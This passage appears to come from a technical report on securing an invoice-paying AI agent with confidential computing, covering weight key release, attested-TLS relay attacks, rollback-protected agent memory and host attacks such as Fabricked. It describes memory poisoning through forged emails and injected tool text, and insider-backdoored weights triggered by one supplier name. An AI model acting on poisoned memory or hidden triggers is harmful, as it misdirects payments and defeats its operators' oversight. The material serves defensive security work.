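A valid chain proves that a real chip produced the report, but an attacker can buy a real chip, so the verifier also compares the measurements with a list of approved ones, called reference values. Otherwise, any genuine enclave could get the key, including one running a program that copies the weights to the attacker.

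The verifier next checks whether the chip maker has revoked any of the certificates and whether the firmware is recent enough. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how researchers at ETH Zurich forged AMD reports through a firmware flaw. AMD has listed firmware updates, but a verifier that ignored the patch level would still trust machines without them.

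Finally, the broker has to deliver the weights key only to that enclave. Before requesting the report, the software in the virtual machine creates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the report data, together with the challenge. The broker encrypts the weights key with that public key. If it sent the weights key unencrypted, the host could copy it in transit, because the host carries all the network traffic.

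NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* splits this work among several programs. An agent in the virtual machine collects the reports and sends them to the broker, which passes them to an attestation service. That service compares them with the reference values and can hand the vendor-specific part to an online service run by NVIDIA or Intel. If everything matches, the agent receives a token and exchanges it for the key. Another program in the virtual machine then gives the key to the software that runs the model.

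Using the online services saves the company from writing its own verifier, but an outage at NVIDIA or Intel could then stop the invoice agent from restarting.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026, an open standard in which a model's builder signs the conditions for decrypting its weights on somebody else's servers. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* gives the example of AI labs whose customers insist on running a valuable model on infrastructure the customers control. If the invoice company bought such a model, the manifest would protect the builder's weights from the company.

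The procedure is similar to the one above. The workload requests a single-use challenge, and its reports tie together the challenge, the measurement and a transport key. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness before it encrypts the weights key for that workload. GPU evidence is mandatory under the standard only "where required", but a builder whose model runs on a GPU should always require it.

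The release includes a test suite of 91 checks across four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10). They test whether the protocol's logic works as written, but they use made-up certificate roots instead of the chip makers' and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. An implementation could therefore pass all 91 and still accept a forged GPU report. The public demonstration is even weaker evidence, since the broker and the workload run in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key.

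OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at two cloud providers. It adds that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files, but this is little evidence that the design is secure. Anyone who plans to rely on the standard has to repeat the hardware test on the machine they will use.

Builders can also withdraw access later by having the broker refuse further requests for the key. This probably has a limited effect on a server that is already running, because the decrypted weights are in its memory and the broker can't take back a key it has already released.

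### What a valid report leaves open

Even with a valid report, the approved software may have a bug that lets an attacker take it over. NVIDIA lists vulnerable inference code among the things its design doesn't protect against.

The launch measurement doesn't cover the weights, which are loaded afterward and need their own check. Encryption with a built-in integrity check helps, because the file will decrypt only if somebody with the key produced it. But the host could still supply older weights if the company had encrypted them with the same key. It is better to put the expected hash of the weights inside the approved image, so that the image's measurement covers the hash, and have the software check the weights against it while loading them. The tokenizer needs the same check.

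Programs that start after launch cause a similar problem. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how the vendor Confidential AI runs customers' software in containers, which are packaged programs that share one operating system. The attestation report covers the operating system but not the containers, because nobody knows at launch which ones will run. Two different containers on the same machine therefore had the same attestation, and a broker that relied on the launch measurement would have given either one the other's key. In the invoice example, a program that only reads email could collect the bank login. Confidential AI therefore gives each workload its own identity and ties the attestation to it.

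*Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample* (Suzaki, 2026) compares attestation reports from several cloud providers. All of the reports showed that the virtual machine was running on a confidential processor, but only some covered the virtual security chip that records the start-up. The reports did not show whether secure boot was on or the storage was encrypted. ANSSI asks providers to allow attestation of all the code that a customer has to trust.

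The report also doesn't show where the machine is. A genuine processor in an attacker's garage, open to physical attack, can produce the same report as one in a guarded data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a second signature from the data centre's owner, for example through a security chip in the server. This assumes that the owner wouldn't risk its reputation by tampering with its own machines, which is plausible for a large cloud provider but less so for a small one.

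Finally, a signature doesn't show that the signing key is still in the chip. According to CyberInsider, researchers have physically extracted such keys from Intel machines and could then produce valid reports without an enclave. The Weight Custody Manifest can't detect this either, and OPAQUE acknowledges the risk. If the verifier accepts every genuine chip, an attacker with one leaked key can impersonate a genuine machine anywhere. AMD's reports include a chip identifier, so a company that knows which servers it rents can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from those servers' chips.

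### A genuine report on the wrong connection

After the company releases the key, the office still needs to know that the connection it uses to send supplier records to the agent ends inside the enclave.

Connections of this kind normally use TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. An ordinary TLS certificate ties a server's name to its public key, and "attested TLS" adds a hardware report. Many designs send the report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on their encryption keys. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues showed that an attacker between the client and the enclave can pass the client's challenge to the enclave, receive a genuine report, and present it on a connection that ends at the attacker's own machine. The report passes the client's check, so the client sends its data to the attacker.

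The defence is to put something in the report that belongs only to the right connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to analyse seven ways of doing this and found that none prevents a relay. Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list who used each method, and the draft's September revision, *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), updates the entry for Meta.

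| Method | What the report contains | Used by | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The random number in the client's TLS greeting | Meta's AI system, at first | An attacker can copy the number into another connection |
| 2 | A separate random challenge | No product listed | The same |
| 3 | The "early exporter", a value computed from the client's greeting | No product listed | The two sides compute it before they share a secret |
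| 4 | The server's public key | No product listed | Fails if the private key leaks |
| 5 | Methods 2 and 3 together | No product listed | Neither part involves a shared secret |
| 6 | Methods 2 and 4 together | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated system | Fails if the private key leaks |
| 7 | Methods 2, 3 and 4 together | An IETF draft | Fails if the private key leaks |

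The timing of the handshake explains why nobody has found a method that works completely. The two sides agree on a shared secret, then use it to derive one key for the rest of the handshake and later another for the data. The data key depends on every message up to the end of the server's part of the handshake, including the certificate that carries the report. To tie the report to the data key, the server would have to include in the report a value that depends on the report. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation during the handshake can bind the report to the handshake key at most, which they consider insufficient because the client's data is encrypted with the data key.

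### How serious the relay problem is

To defeat method 1 in the table, an attacker only needs to sit on the network path and doesn't have to steal anything. To defeat the methods that include the public key, the attacker must first get the matching private key out of the enclave. NIST's official record, *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, lists physical access, a side channel or a processor flaw as ways an attacker could extract it. The record covers a vulnerability in Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on confidential data, and rates it 7.5 out of 10.

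Cocos AI's developers confirmed the problem in Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina's *TLS and TEEs*, but point out that their software creates a new key for each connection. An attacker would therefore have to steal the key during the handshake, and someone able to read the enclave's memory that quickly could probably take the data directly. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines, treats designs that include the server's certificate as robust and assumes that a leak would require a physical attack.

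Sardar and colleagues reply that private keys can also leak because somebody created them outside the enclave and installed them later, or because a bug in the code exposes them. For services that use one TLS key for months, this seems the stronger argument. It matters less for the release of the weights key, because the broker's procedure resembles method 6, with a new key pair for each launch. An attacker who relays the report therefore receives an encrypted package they can't open.

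Sardar and colleagues also compare severity scores and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because it sets their score of 7.5 against 5.9 for the AMD flaw that lets a host forge reports, and it includes no scores for two physical attacks that never received a vulnerability number.

### Replies and repairs

Sardar's team first told a vendor about the problem in October 2025. Cocos AI published its advisory in March 2026, when no patch was available. According to Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, version 0.9.0 ties the report to the handshake key, which is the most that attestation during the handshake can achieve.

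Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast, its software for running confidential containers, on 29 July. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), a vulnerability entry from late September, describes the weakness differently. Older versions accepted a valid report from any machine, as long as it showed the expected software and patch level. An attacker who had compromised just one machine of their own and could intercept the network traffic could therefore impersonate the real service.

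Meta's system serves WhatsApp, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The security firm Trail of Bits had audited the system without finding the relay attack, and Miladinovic and colleagues note that the audit didn't use formal methods. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its vulnerable code in July. Sardar and colleagues expect ten more vulnerability entries for attestation during the handshake. Reviewers have not yet settled the scores for these entries, one of which is currently 9.8.

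The IETF's working group on the subject, SEAT, has competing drafts. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn on 23 July. A successor still sends a report during the handshake and can optionally send another later. Sardar and colleagues say that attackers can still relay the first report, and that if the later one fixes this, the first adds only complexity. They want developers to move to attestation after the handshake.

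In that design, the client and the server finish the TLS handshake and each computes an "exporter", a value derived from that connection's secrets. The server puts its exporter in a new report. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the enclave, with different secrets, so the exporter in the enclave's report doesn't match the client's. The check works even if the attacker has stolen the server's TLS key. The client must not send anything confidential until it has checked the report, because the connection is already open.

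Session binding can be hard to scale and to add to existing software. Flashbots, a blockchain infrastructure company, first bound the report to a certificate and later to each session. *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance* explains why the company found session binding a poor fit for large systems. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, a tool that adds a report to each session without changes to the application or its TLS library.

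*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026), from the confidential computing vendor Anjuna, recommends avoiding the problem by attesting each enclave first, giving it a shared secret, and using that secret to authenticate the connection. An impostor without the secret can't connect. This is a sensible design for the invoice company, which already has a broker that could hand out the secret. But Van Lare goes too far in claiming that only an attested enclave could ever hold the secret. If the secret leaks, an attacker can impersonate the enclave until somebody replaces the secret, so the design relies on the same assumption as method 6, and for longer.

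### Asking again while the agent runs

A report is out of date as soon as something changes, and the invoice agent may run for months. The company could ask for a new report every hour or before every payment. Producing one took 0.8 to 1.1 seconds in the dataset tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues, which is fast enough for an agent that pays invoices.

The launch measurement describes the virtual machine at launch and doesn't change while it runs, so if an attacker takes over the agent through a bug an hour later, a new report will still contain the approved hash. The new report can show that the enclave is still there, that the GPU is still in confidential mode, and which later events the software has added to its registers. Compromised software wouldn't record its malicious actions there, though it couldn't remove entries made before the attack.

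Repeated checks are more useful when access depends on them. The company could keep the bank login at the broker and release a short-lived credential for each payment after checking a fresh report. It could then refuse credentials to a machine whose firmware had become vulnerable, without having to remove anything from the machine. A hijacked agent that still produced a good report would get its credential, so the office would also need to check the payment itself.

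### Reports about the model

The report data can also carry facts about a model. *Laminator* (2024) was the first software framework to use hardware attestation for this. It ran a task such as training or testing a model inside an Intel SGX enclave, hashed the inputs and outputs, and had the hardware sign the hashes. A builder could then prove a model's test score without revealing the model. Laminator had to run the whole computation inside one enclave, which isn't practical for large language models.

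PAL*M extends the idea to a TDX virtual machine with an H100. The signed evidence for a single answer covers hashes of the question, weights, tokenizer and answer, plus the GPU's report. For a longer session, it also covers earlier questions and answers. The company's office could check that the approved weights produced a payment instruction from a particular invoice and record. This closes the gap left by the launch measurement but, like a hash check at loading, does not detect bits that flip later in GPU memory.

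The same method can cover training, if the company has somebody tune the model on its old invoices. A builder could prove that a model came from a particular dataset, and the company could combine that evidence with the evidence for each answer. Training software reads records from disk in random order, and an ordinary hash of the sequence would come out differently each time. PAL*M instead multiplies the hashes together modulo a large prime:

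h(record 1, position 1) × h(record 2, position 2) × … × h(record n, position n)

The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so each record's position is included. If the host swaps records on the disk, the result changes.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations, but it was much higher for work that reads a lot of data and does little with it. Computing statistics over a collection of books took 577 minutes with the records on disk, compared with 332 without the hashing. They give the overhead as 42.5% because they divide by the longer time, but the task took 74% longer. With the data in protected memory, the overhead was negligible. They also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif, assuming that the hardware works and nobody attacks it physically.

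*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies attestation to what an agent does. The system turns a user's request into a list of expected actions, checks each action against the list before the agent takes it, and records the verdict in a log that the hardware signs along with the hash of the weights. Attestation added under 1% overhead. In the invoice example, an auditor could confirm that the agent looked up the supplier before paying. The system assumes that the planning model and the weights came from a trusted source.

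### Who approves the approved values

Every comparison in the procedure depends on the reference values, so whoever sets them decides which machines receive the key. In NVIDIA's design, the model provider defines the approved measurements, and the key-release authority keeps the reference values and the release policy. The IETF's *CoRIM* (2026), a draft format for these values, names manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible sources.

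This arrangement makes the insider at the model's builder more dangerous. The insider can already alter the weights before anyone hashes them, and one who can also add a measurement to the approved list can get tampered serving software past every check. If the company keeps its own list, the insider can't change it directly, but the company probably copies the values from the builder's release notes, which would match the tampered release.

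Requiring signatures from two people at the builder would stop an insider who works alone. A public log of releases can also keep an insider from secretly giving one customer a special build, if devices check servers against it. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build of its Private Cloud Compute service in such a log, and its devices talk only to servers whose measurements match an entry. Outsiders can also test the published software.

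An independent party can also vouch for the infrastructure. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026) reports that the certificate company DigiCert announced such a service for Google Cloud in June 2026. With this service, Google is no longer the only one vouching for its machines, but the service doesn't address what the builder put into the model.

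Logs and second signatures work better for code than for weights, because a reviewer can read a program or rebuild it from source and compare the hashes. Reading 70 billion weights would not reveal that the model will misread one supplier's account number, and repeating the training to compare the result would be far too expensive for a customer. The company can at least hold back each new release and test it on old invoices, which would catch general damage but probably not a change triggered only by one particular name.

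## Keeping agent memory intact across restarts

Unlike the weights, the supplier records have no fixed hash to check against, and they have to persist after the enclave shuts down. When the virtual machine stops, its protected memory disappears, and the next one starts with whatever the host provides from disk. The records often sit in a database outside the enclave even while the agent is running.

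### Building a store the host can't alter

The agent's software encrypts each record before it leaves the enclave. It uses authenticated encryption, which adds a tag for detecting any change to the data, as with messages to the GPU.

The key that encrypts an agent's memory has to survive a restart without the host learning it. Sealing means encrypting data under a key that the processor derives from the enclave's measurement and a secret in the chip. After a restart, only the same software on the same processor gets the same key, so other software can't decrypt the data. A key broker can do almost the same job by releasing the storage key only to an enclave with the approved measurement.

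The host can still delete a record or restore an older copy, so the software builds a hash tree over the whole store, like the one over MemLineage's log. If the tree joins hashes in pairs and covers 100,000 records, saving one record means recomputing about 17 hashes, ending with the root at the top.

The last step ties the root to a monotonic counter, a number that software can raise but nobody can lower. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The software combines the root with the counter's value, signs the result, and stores it on the untrusted disk. When it next reads the store, it checks the signature, compares the signed counter value with the counter's current value, and then checks the data against the root.

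An Intel employee explained in *SGX enclaves*, a thread on the company's forum, that the processor doesn't directly protect sealed data from rollback, so developers need to use a monotonic counter.

### The revoked account

Suppose version 41 of the agent's memory lists a supplier's longtime account. A thief takes over that account and the supplier warns the company, so the agent saves version 42, which marks the account as revoked and lists a new one. An administrator working with the thief then stops the virtual machine, restores yesterday's copy of the disk, and restarts the machine.

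The software hasn't changed, so its measurement is correct and it gets its keys. The records in version 41 decrypt properly, and their signatures are valid because the agent did write them. The hash tree matches the signed root because both come from version 41. The agent therefore pays the thief unless the software also checks a counter. If it does, it finds that the signed root contains the number 41 while the counter is at 42, and refuses to continue.

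| What the host does | Authenticated encryption | Signature on each record | Hash tree | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the records | Prevents it | No help | No help | No help |
| Changes part of a record | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it | Not needed |
| Puts back the old copy of one record | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Not needed |
| Restores all of version 41 while the agent runs | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Not needed |
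| Restores all of version 41 and restarts the agent | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Passes on a forged email | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A running agent keeps the current root in protected memory, so it can detect an old copy of the disk without the counter. The attack therefore requires a restart, which the host can force at any time.

An agent restored to an old state can also pay twice, because it has forgotten the first payment. *ROTE* (Matetic, 2017) gives the example of a customer who transfers a whole balance of 200, has the application restarted with its old state, and then transfers another 100.

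### Crashes that look like attacks

The software can't update the counter and the disk at the same instant. If it raises the counter to 42 and the machine crashes before version 42 reaches the disk, the disk still holds version 41. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) notes that the software can't distinguish this crash from a rollback attack, which leaves the same mismatch.

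The software could write version 42 first, raise the counter afterwards, and accept a disk that is one version ahead. The host could then let the agent write a version 42 that contains the revocation, deliberately crash the machine before the counter rises, restart it from version 41, and withhold the supplier's warning. The agent would write another version 42 without the revocation, and the host could choose between two validly signed versions. Burke and colleagues use a remedy from an earlier system, Ariadne. After every crash, the software raises the counter by two, here from 41 to 43, so no leftover version 42 can ever become current.

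With either order, the host can still refuse to save anything. It can keep the old account in use indefinitely by crashing the machine whenever the agent tries to record the revocation. The office should treat the revocation as complete only when it receives a signed confirmation that the new version is in force, and block payments to that supplier until then.

*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) avoids most of the counter updates by raising the counter only once per run, however many records change. When its service starts, it compares the counter with the version number in its database and exits if they differ. Otherwise, it raises the counter before accepting any requests, which leaves the database's version number behind until an orderly shutdown makes the two equal again. After a crash they still differ, so the service won't restart until someone decides what to do. For the invoice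 company, this means a malicious host could force a manual recovery at any time by crashing the service.

### Software updates and new machines

An updated agent has a new measurement, so the processor derives a different key and the new version can't read what the old one sealed. The key can instead be derived from the identity of the software's signer, so that every release from the same builder gets the same key. But then an old release with a known vulnerability can also read the sealed data. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes this attack, in which someone reinstalls an outdated enclave to regain access to its data. Its system tracks the latest approved version number and makes every newer version go through an update procedure that carries the data forward.

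In such a procedure, the old enclave can check the new one's attestation report and then send it the storage key. A company with a broker can instead add the new measurement to its approved list, start the new release, and remove the old measurement. If the company forgets the last step, the host can start the old release, and the broker will give that release the key to the current records.

Moving an agent to another server raises a similar problem, because both the sealing secret and any hardware counter are tied to one chip. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes sending the old counter's value along with the enclave. The new counter starts at zero, and the software adds the old value to it, so a store at version 42 continues with 43. If the old value doesn't load correctly, the program stops.

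### Where to keep the counter

Intel's first SGX processors had trusted counters, but TDX and SEV-SNP, which the invoice company would use, have none. The SGX counters were slow, taking on the order of 100 milliseconds per increment, and wore out within a couple of days of constant use. According to *CRISP* (2024), the counters in a TPM, a separate security chip on the motherboard, have the same problems. CRISP instead uses the protected counter in the eMMC flash memory of a small USB computer, because that counter is faster and lasts much longer, but a company that rents its servers usually can't plug in its own hardware.

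Speed and wear matter less for an agent that saves few records. Ten increments per second adds up to more than a million in a couple of days. At one increment per invoice, an agent that processes 200 invoices a day would take well over a decade to use that many.

Busier systems can update the counter less often. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) suggests periodically writing a hash of the dataset to the counter and letting the administrator decide how much to buffer between updates. Buffered changes have no rollback protection. If the counter is updated hourly, the host can discard up to an hour of changes, so a revocation should trigger an immediate update.

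Enclaves on several machines can also keep the counter for one another. In ROTE, which Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) built for SGX, an enclave notifies the others when it saves a new version and retrieves the latest number from them after a restart. An attacker can break the protection only by resetting every participating machine. Matetic reports an added delay of 1 to 2 milliseconds per update on a fast network. If one cloud provider owns all the machines, however, a single administrator may be able to reset them all. Dinis, in an extended abstract on replicated enclaves, describes a similar service that ensures untrusted cloud storage returns the latest version of the data and runs about as fast as ordinary replication.

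The clients of a service can also detect rollbacks themselves, without a hardware counter. In *Rollback and Forking Detection*, all the clients jointly remember what they have seen, so an old state conflicts with their memory. The system also tells a client when enough of the others, typically a majority, have acknowledged its request.

The invoice company could use a simpler version of this, because its key broker is already outside the host's reach. After each change, the agent could send the broker the new root and version number. At a restart, the broker would check that the disk matches them before releasing the storage key. The agent couldn't save anything while the office was offline, and restoring the broker from an old backup would also restore an old version number.

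| Where the counter is | Delay per update | What could defeat it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX processor | About 100 ms | Breaking the chip's protection | Wears out; missing from TDX and SEV-SNP |
| TPM | Also slow | Breaking or replacing the chip | Wears out; tied to one server |
| eMMC flash memory | Lower than a TPM's | Breaking or replacing the device | Needs extra hardware |
| Enclaves on several machines | 1–2 ms on a fast network | Resetting all of them | More machines and complex software |
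| The service's clients | Little beyond the request itself | Clients that lose their own records | Detection depends on clients taking part |
| The company's broker | One message to the office | Restoring the broker from an old backup | An office outage stops the agent |

### Genuine records in the wrong place

If the hash tree covers the records but not the index that leads to them, the host can still send the agent to record 88214 instead of record 88213. The company can prevent this by putting the index under the same root, adding each record's number and supplier name to the authenticated data, and having the payment code compare that name with the one on the invoice.

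A host that runs the search itself can return the note with the supplier's old account and leave out the note that revoked it. The old note is still in the current hash tree, so it passes an ordinary inclusion check, which confirms that a record belongs to the store but not that the search returned everything relevant. The search should therefore run inside the enclave, and a revocation should replace the supplier's record instead of being stored as a separate note.

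Backups have a similar pointer problem. A company restoring a backup after a fault chooses from a list of those available. Burke and colleagues point out that the host can supply an old list, with its matching signature and data, to steer the administrator to a version of the host's choosing. Their system, REBOUND, keeps the version history, the list of backups and a log of every change under one root tied to the current counter. Each restore creates a new version, so returning from version 42 to version 40 creates version 43 with the old content and a note of where it came from. REBOUND also allows a version to be marked as permanently ineligible. In tests on software releases, the checks added less than a second to a simple build, and looking up an object's history after 100 releases took under 13 milliseconds. The delays might differ for agents with many small records.

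Even a legitimate restore can bring back the thief's account. If the company returns to version 40 to remove a damaged record, it also loses the revocation it made in version 42. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a separate revocation counter for each piece of memory. Anything the agent derives from a source records the source's counter at that time. When the owner revokes the source, its counter goes from 0 to 1, and a restored summary that still records 0 is no longer trusted. The current counters stay outside the backups, so a restore can't reset them. Nobody has yet implemented this design, and its counters would need the same rollback protection as the root to resist a malicious host.

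### MemTrust

*MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to an entire agent memory system, including documents, similarity search and a graph of facts. The prototype runs on AMD SEV-SNP and performs searches inside the enclave. It splits files into blocks, typically 4 or 64 KB, encrypts each one with authenticated encryption, and covers them with a hash tree. It stores the root of the tree in the enclave's own permanent memory or in a separate counter service. SEV-SNP has no trusted counter, so rollback protection depends on the service, and the paper does not report the service's latency.

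The storage keys are derived from the enclave's measurement, and the encrypted files can be read only on one particular processor. If that processor fails, the records are lost unless the company has another way to recover the key. The paper leaves recovery keys and moves between providers to future work. The measurement also covers the rules on which agent may read which records, so changing a rule could change the storage key unless the company uses an update procedure.

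Zhou and colleagues put the overhead at less than 20%. That matches their figures for storage, where random access loses 15% to 20% of its throughput and sequential access less than 8%, but it doesn't include their protection against a host that watches which records a search touches. In its mildest setting, that protection runs one decoy search for every real one, which doubles the computing work and halves the number of searches per second. A company with a few thousand suppliers can accept that slowdown, but a large shared memory service might not.

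MemTrust deletes a record by destroying its encryption key. The deletion is final only if the key store also has rollback protection, because restoring an old copy of the store could bring the key back.

The system also lets memories fade. Each has a strength S, and after t days without use its score is e^(−t/S). If S is 30 days, a memory unused for 90 days scores e^(−3), or about 0.05. The system archives memories with low scores and strengthens those that are used successfully. A supplier's account number would gain strength with every payment, while a separate note revoking it might fade if searches rarely returned it, so the company should exempt revocations from fading.

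### Memory that several agents share

MemTrust, by Zhou and colleagues, is meant to let agents from different vendors share one memory, so that a user can describe a project to a chat agent and have a coding agent continue from there. An agent proves its identity once and gets an access token that works only on its own secure connection and with one AMD chip, so a thief can't use it elsewhere. However, MemTrust sends the attestation report during the TLS handshake, a design open to relay attacks.

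Suppose one agent reads the company's email and another makes payments, both using the same memory. The host could start two copies of the memory service from the same disk and connect each agent to a different one. The email agent would record the revocation in its copy, while the payment agent kept reading the old account from the other. Both copies would be authentic and internally consistent. Raising the counter at start-up, as *Trust Management as a Service* does, stops the second copy because its version no longer matches. Clients can also detect the split by comparing what they have seen. Forough and colleagues describe freshness, provenance and common access rules across attested agents as conditional, so a buyer can't assume that a product provides them just because each agent has a valid report.

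Attestation identifies the software that wrote a shared record, but it doesn't show whether a forged email misled that software. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in software alone. The agent that plans and acts never sees text from web pages or tools directly. It receives a placeholder, and the text becomes available only after a person or a checking model has approved the exact value. With enough approvals from different users, a shared entry becomes available to everyone without further checks. In one test, up to 90 agents built shared knowledge for customer-service tasks. The researchers tried to inject false entries directly, and none gained that status.

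An approval in PerMIT covers one exact value for one tool, with no limit on time or purpose. If somebody approved the supplier's old account for bank transfers in March, the approval would still stand after the June revocation unless the company removed it, and the agent could use the account for a different supplier. Approvals from many users are also weak evidence if they all read the same forged page.

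ClawMMU is stricter about payments. It gives text from tools and web pages the lowest level of authority, and a summary can't have more authority than its least trusted source. The model's own writing also gets the lowest level, because injected text may have influenced it. If an agent summarises a forged invoice and weeks later proposes a payment to the account in that summary, the software traces the account back to the invoice and blocks the payment until the owner approves it. Amounts on genuine invoices also come from outside, so the invoice company might have to approve nearly every payment unless it exempts amounts from the check.

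### A false record, faithfully kept

Encryption, sealing, the hash tree and the counter all keep a record as the agent wrote it, even if it contains a false account number from a forged email, a web page or a tool result. They also stop an administrator from quietly correcting the mistake on disk. MemLineage checks where a record came from, and Proof-of-Execution Memory checks whether a claimed step took place. These checks do more against false records than any of the hardware.

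Narayan and colleagues write that encrypted memory of the MemTrust kind is needed to "permanently eliminate" the vulnerability their paper describes. But they mostly describe attacks that plant false memories through the agent's ordinary inputs. The MemTrust feature they cite, re-encrypting active and forgotten memories under different keys, hides from the host how much the agent has forgotten but does not affect whether a memory is true. Zhou and colleagues themselves say a memory system needs to screen its inputs for malicious data, though the intake process they describe mainly hides personal details and traffic patterns. Jiang and colleagues are more careful about their own system, writing that "Trust denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness."

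Narayan and colleagues argue more convincingly that a verifiable history lets someone trace and reverse a false belief. If the company learns in June that an email from March was forged, a protected log can show which records came from that email, as long as the agent noted its sources at the time. The company can then revoke those records and review the payments that relied on them.

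## How a malicious host has broken the protection

The sealed keys, counters and signed reports described so far all depend on the processor keeping the host out of the enclave's memory. Researchers have repeatedly broken into that memory using only software and firmware that the host controls, without physical access to the machine.

They could do this because the host still manages the physical machine. It chooses which processor core runs the virtual machine and what runs beside it. It allocates physical memory, supplies the firmware that sets up the routes data takes through the chip, and delivers interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and run other code. The chip has to treat each of these as input from a possible attacker, and most of the attacks below exploit an input the chip didn't check.

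False interrupts are the simplest example of how a malicious host can break the protection. When a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server executes an instruction that needs the hypervisor's help, the processor raises an interrupt, and code inside the virtual machine responds by copying data to or from the hypervisor. *WeSee* (2024) found that the hypervisor could send this interrupt itself, because the code never checked whether the virtual machine had asked for help. A related attack, Heckler, used false interrupts against both SEV-SNP and TDX, according to SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks*. Defences against both attacks now exist, but later attacks went deeper into the hardware.

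### Fabricked

AMD builds its server processors from several small chips joined by a network called Infinity Fabric. Routing rules determine whether the network sends each memory request to the memory modules or to a device such as a network card. At start-up, AMD's security processor, a small separate core that acts as the root of trust, sets the rules for memory and locks them. The motherboard's start-up firmware then sets the rules for devices. SEV-SNP treats this firmware as untrusted and does not verify it.

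*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) reports two faults in this arrangement. The firmware is supposed to ask the security processor to lock the device rules as well, but the security processor didn't check that the firmware had done so. Modified firmware could leave out the request, and the server would still start with SEV-SNP switched on. The second fault was that the network compared the security processor's own requests to main memory with the device rules first, although it didn't do this for requests from the main cores.

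The attackers used both faults against the table that records who owns each page of memory. When SEV-SNP starts, the security processor writes the table's first entries into main memory. The malicious host changes a device rule so that these writes go to an address where no device responds, and the network discards them. The security processor continues as if the writes had succeeded, but the table still holds whatever the host put there beforehand. Some entries protect the memory that holds the table, so a host that controls those entries can rewrite the table at any time.

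From there the researchers reached the virtual machine's contents through its debug mode, which lets the host have the security processor decrypt or change protected memory. An attestation report shows whether a virtual machine started in this mode, so the attacker waits until after attestation to turn it on. The setting is in an encrypted page that only the ownership table protects. SEV-SNP keeps no hash of memory, so the attacker can overwrite the encrypted setting with arbitrary data. The overwritten setting decrypts to a random value, which turns debugging on half the time. Over 1,006 runs, turning it on took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds, and never more than 21 attempts. The virtual machine can't detect the failed attempts or the successful one.

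The same page holds the measurement, so the host can also forge reports. It launches the approved software, copies the encrypted measurement, launches its own software, and overwrites the new measurement with the copy before anyone requests a report. The attack worked every time. The signature on the report is genuine because the chip signs it with its own key. In the invoice example, the broker would find a valid certificate chain and the right hash, then send the weights key and the bank login to the attacker's program.

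Schlüter and colleagues tested one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. They had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4, and didn't try rented cloud machines because bad firmware might have disabled them. AMD's bulletin on the flaw, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), describes it as affecting "some Zen 5-based products" but also lists fixes for the older EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 series. Customers on any of these processors should insist on the fix.

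The attacker has to control the start-up firmware as well as the hypervisor. Many motherboard makers allow only firmware they have signed, which might stop an intruder who had taken over just the hypervisor but wouldn't stop a cloud provider that designs its own boards.

AMD attributes the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, to the missing check on the lock, and released firmware fixes between 26 November and 15 December 2025. Schlüter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the order in which the network applies its rules is a design choice or a hardware bug, or whether changing it would require a new processor.

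### Other attacks on the ownership table

The table has 16 bytes for every 4 KB page, so a server with 4 TiB of memory needs a 16 GiB table, far too large to keep on the chip. AMD stores it in main memory, where its own entries protect it once they have been filled in. Until then, the security processor relies on temporary barriers to block the main cores from accessing it.

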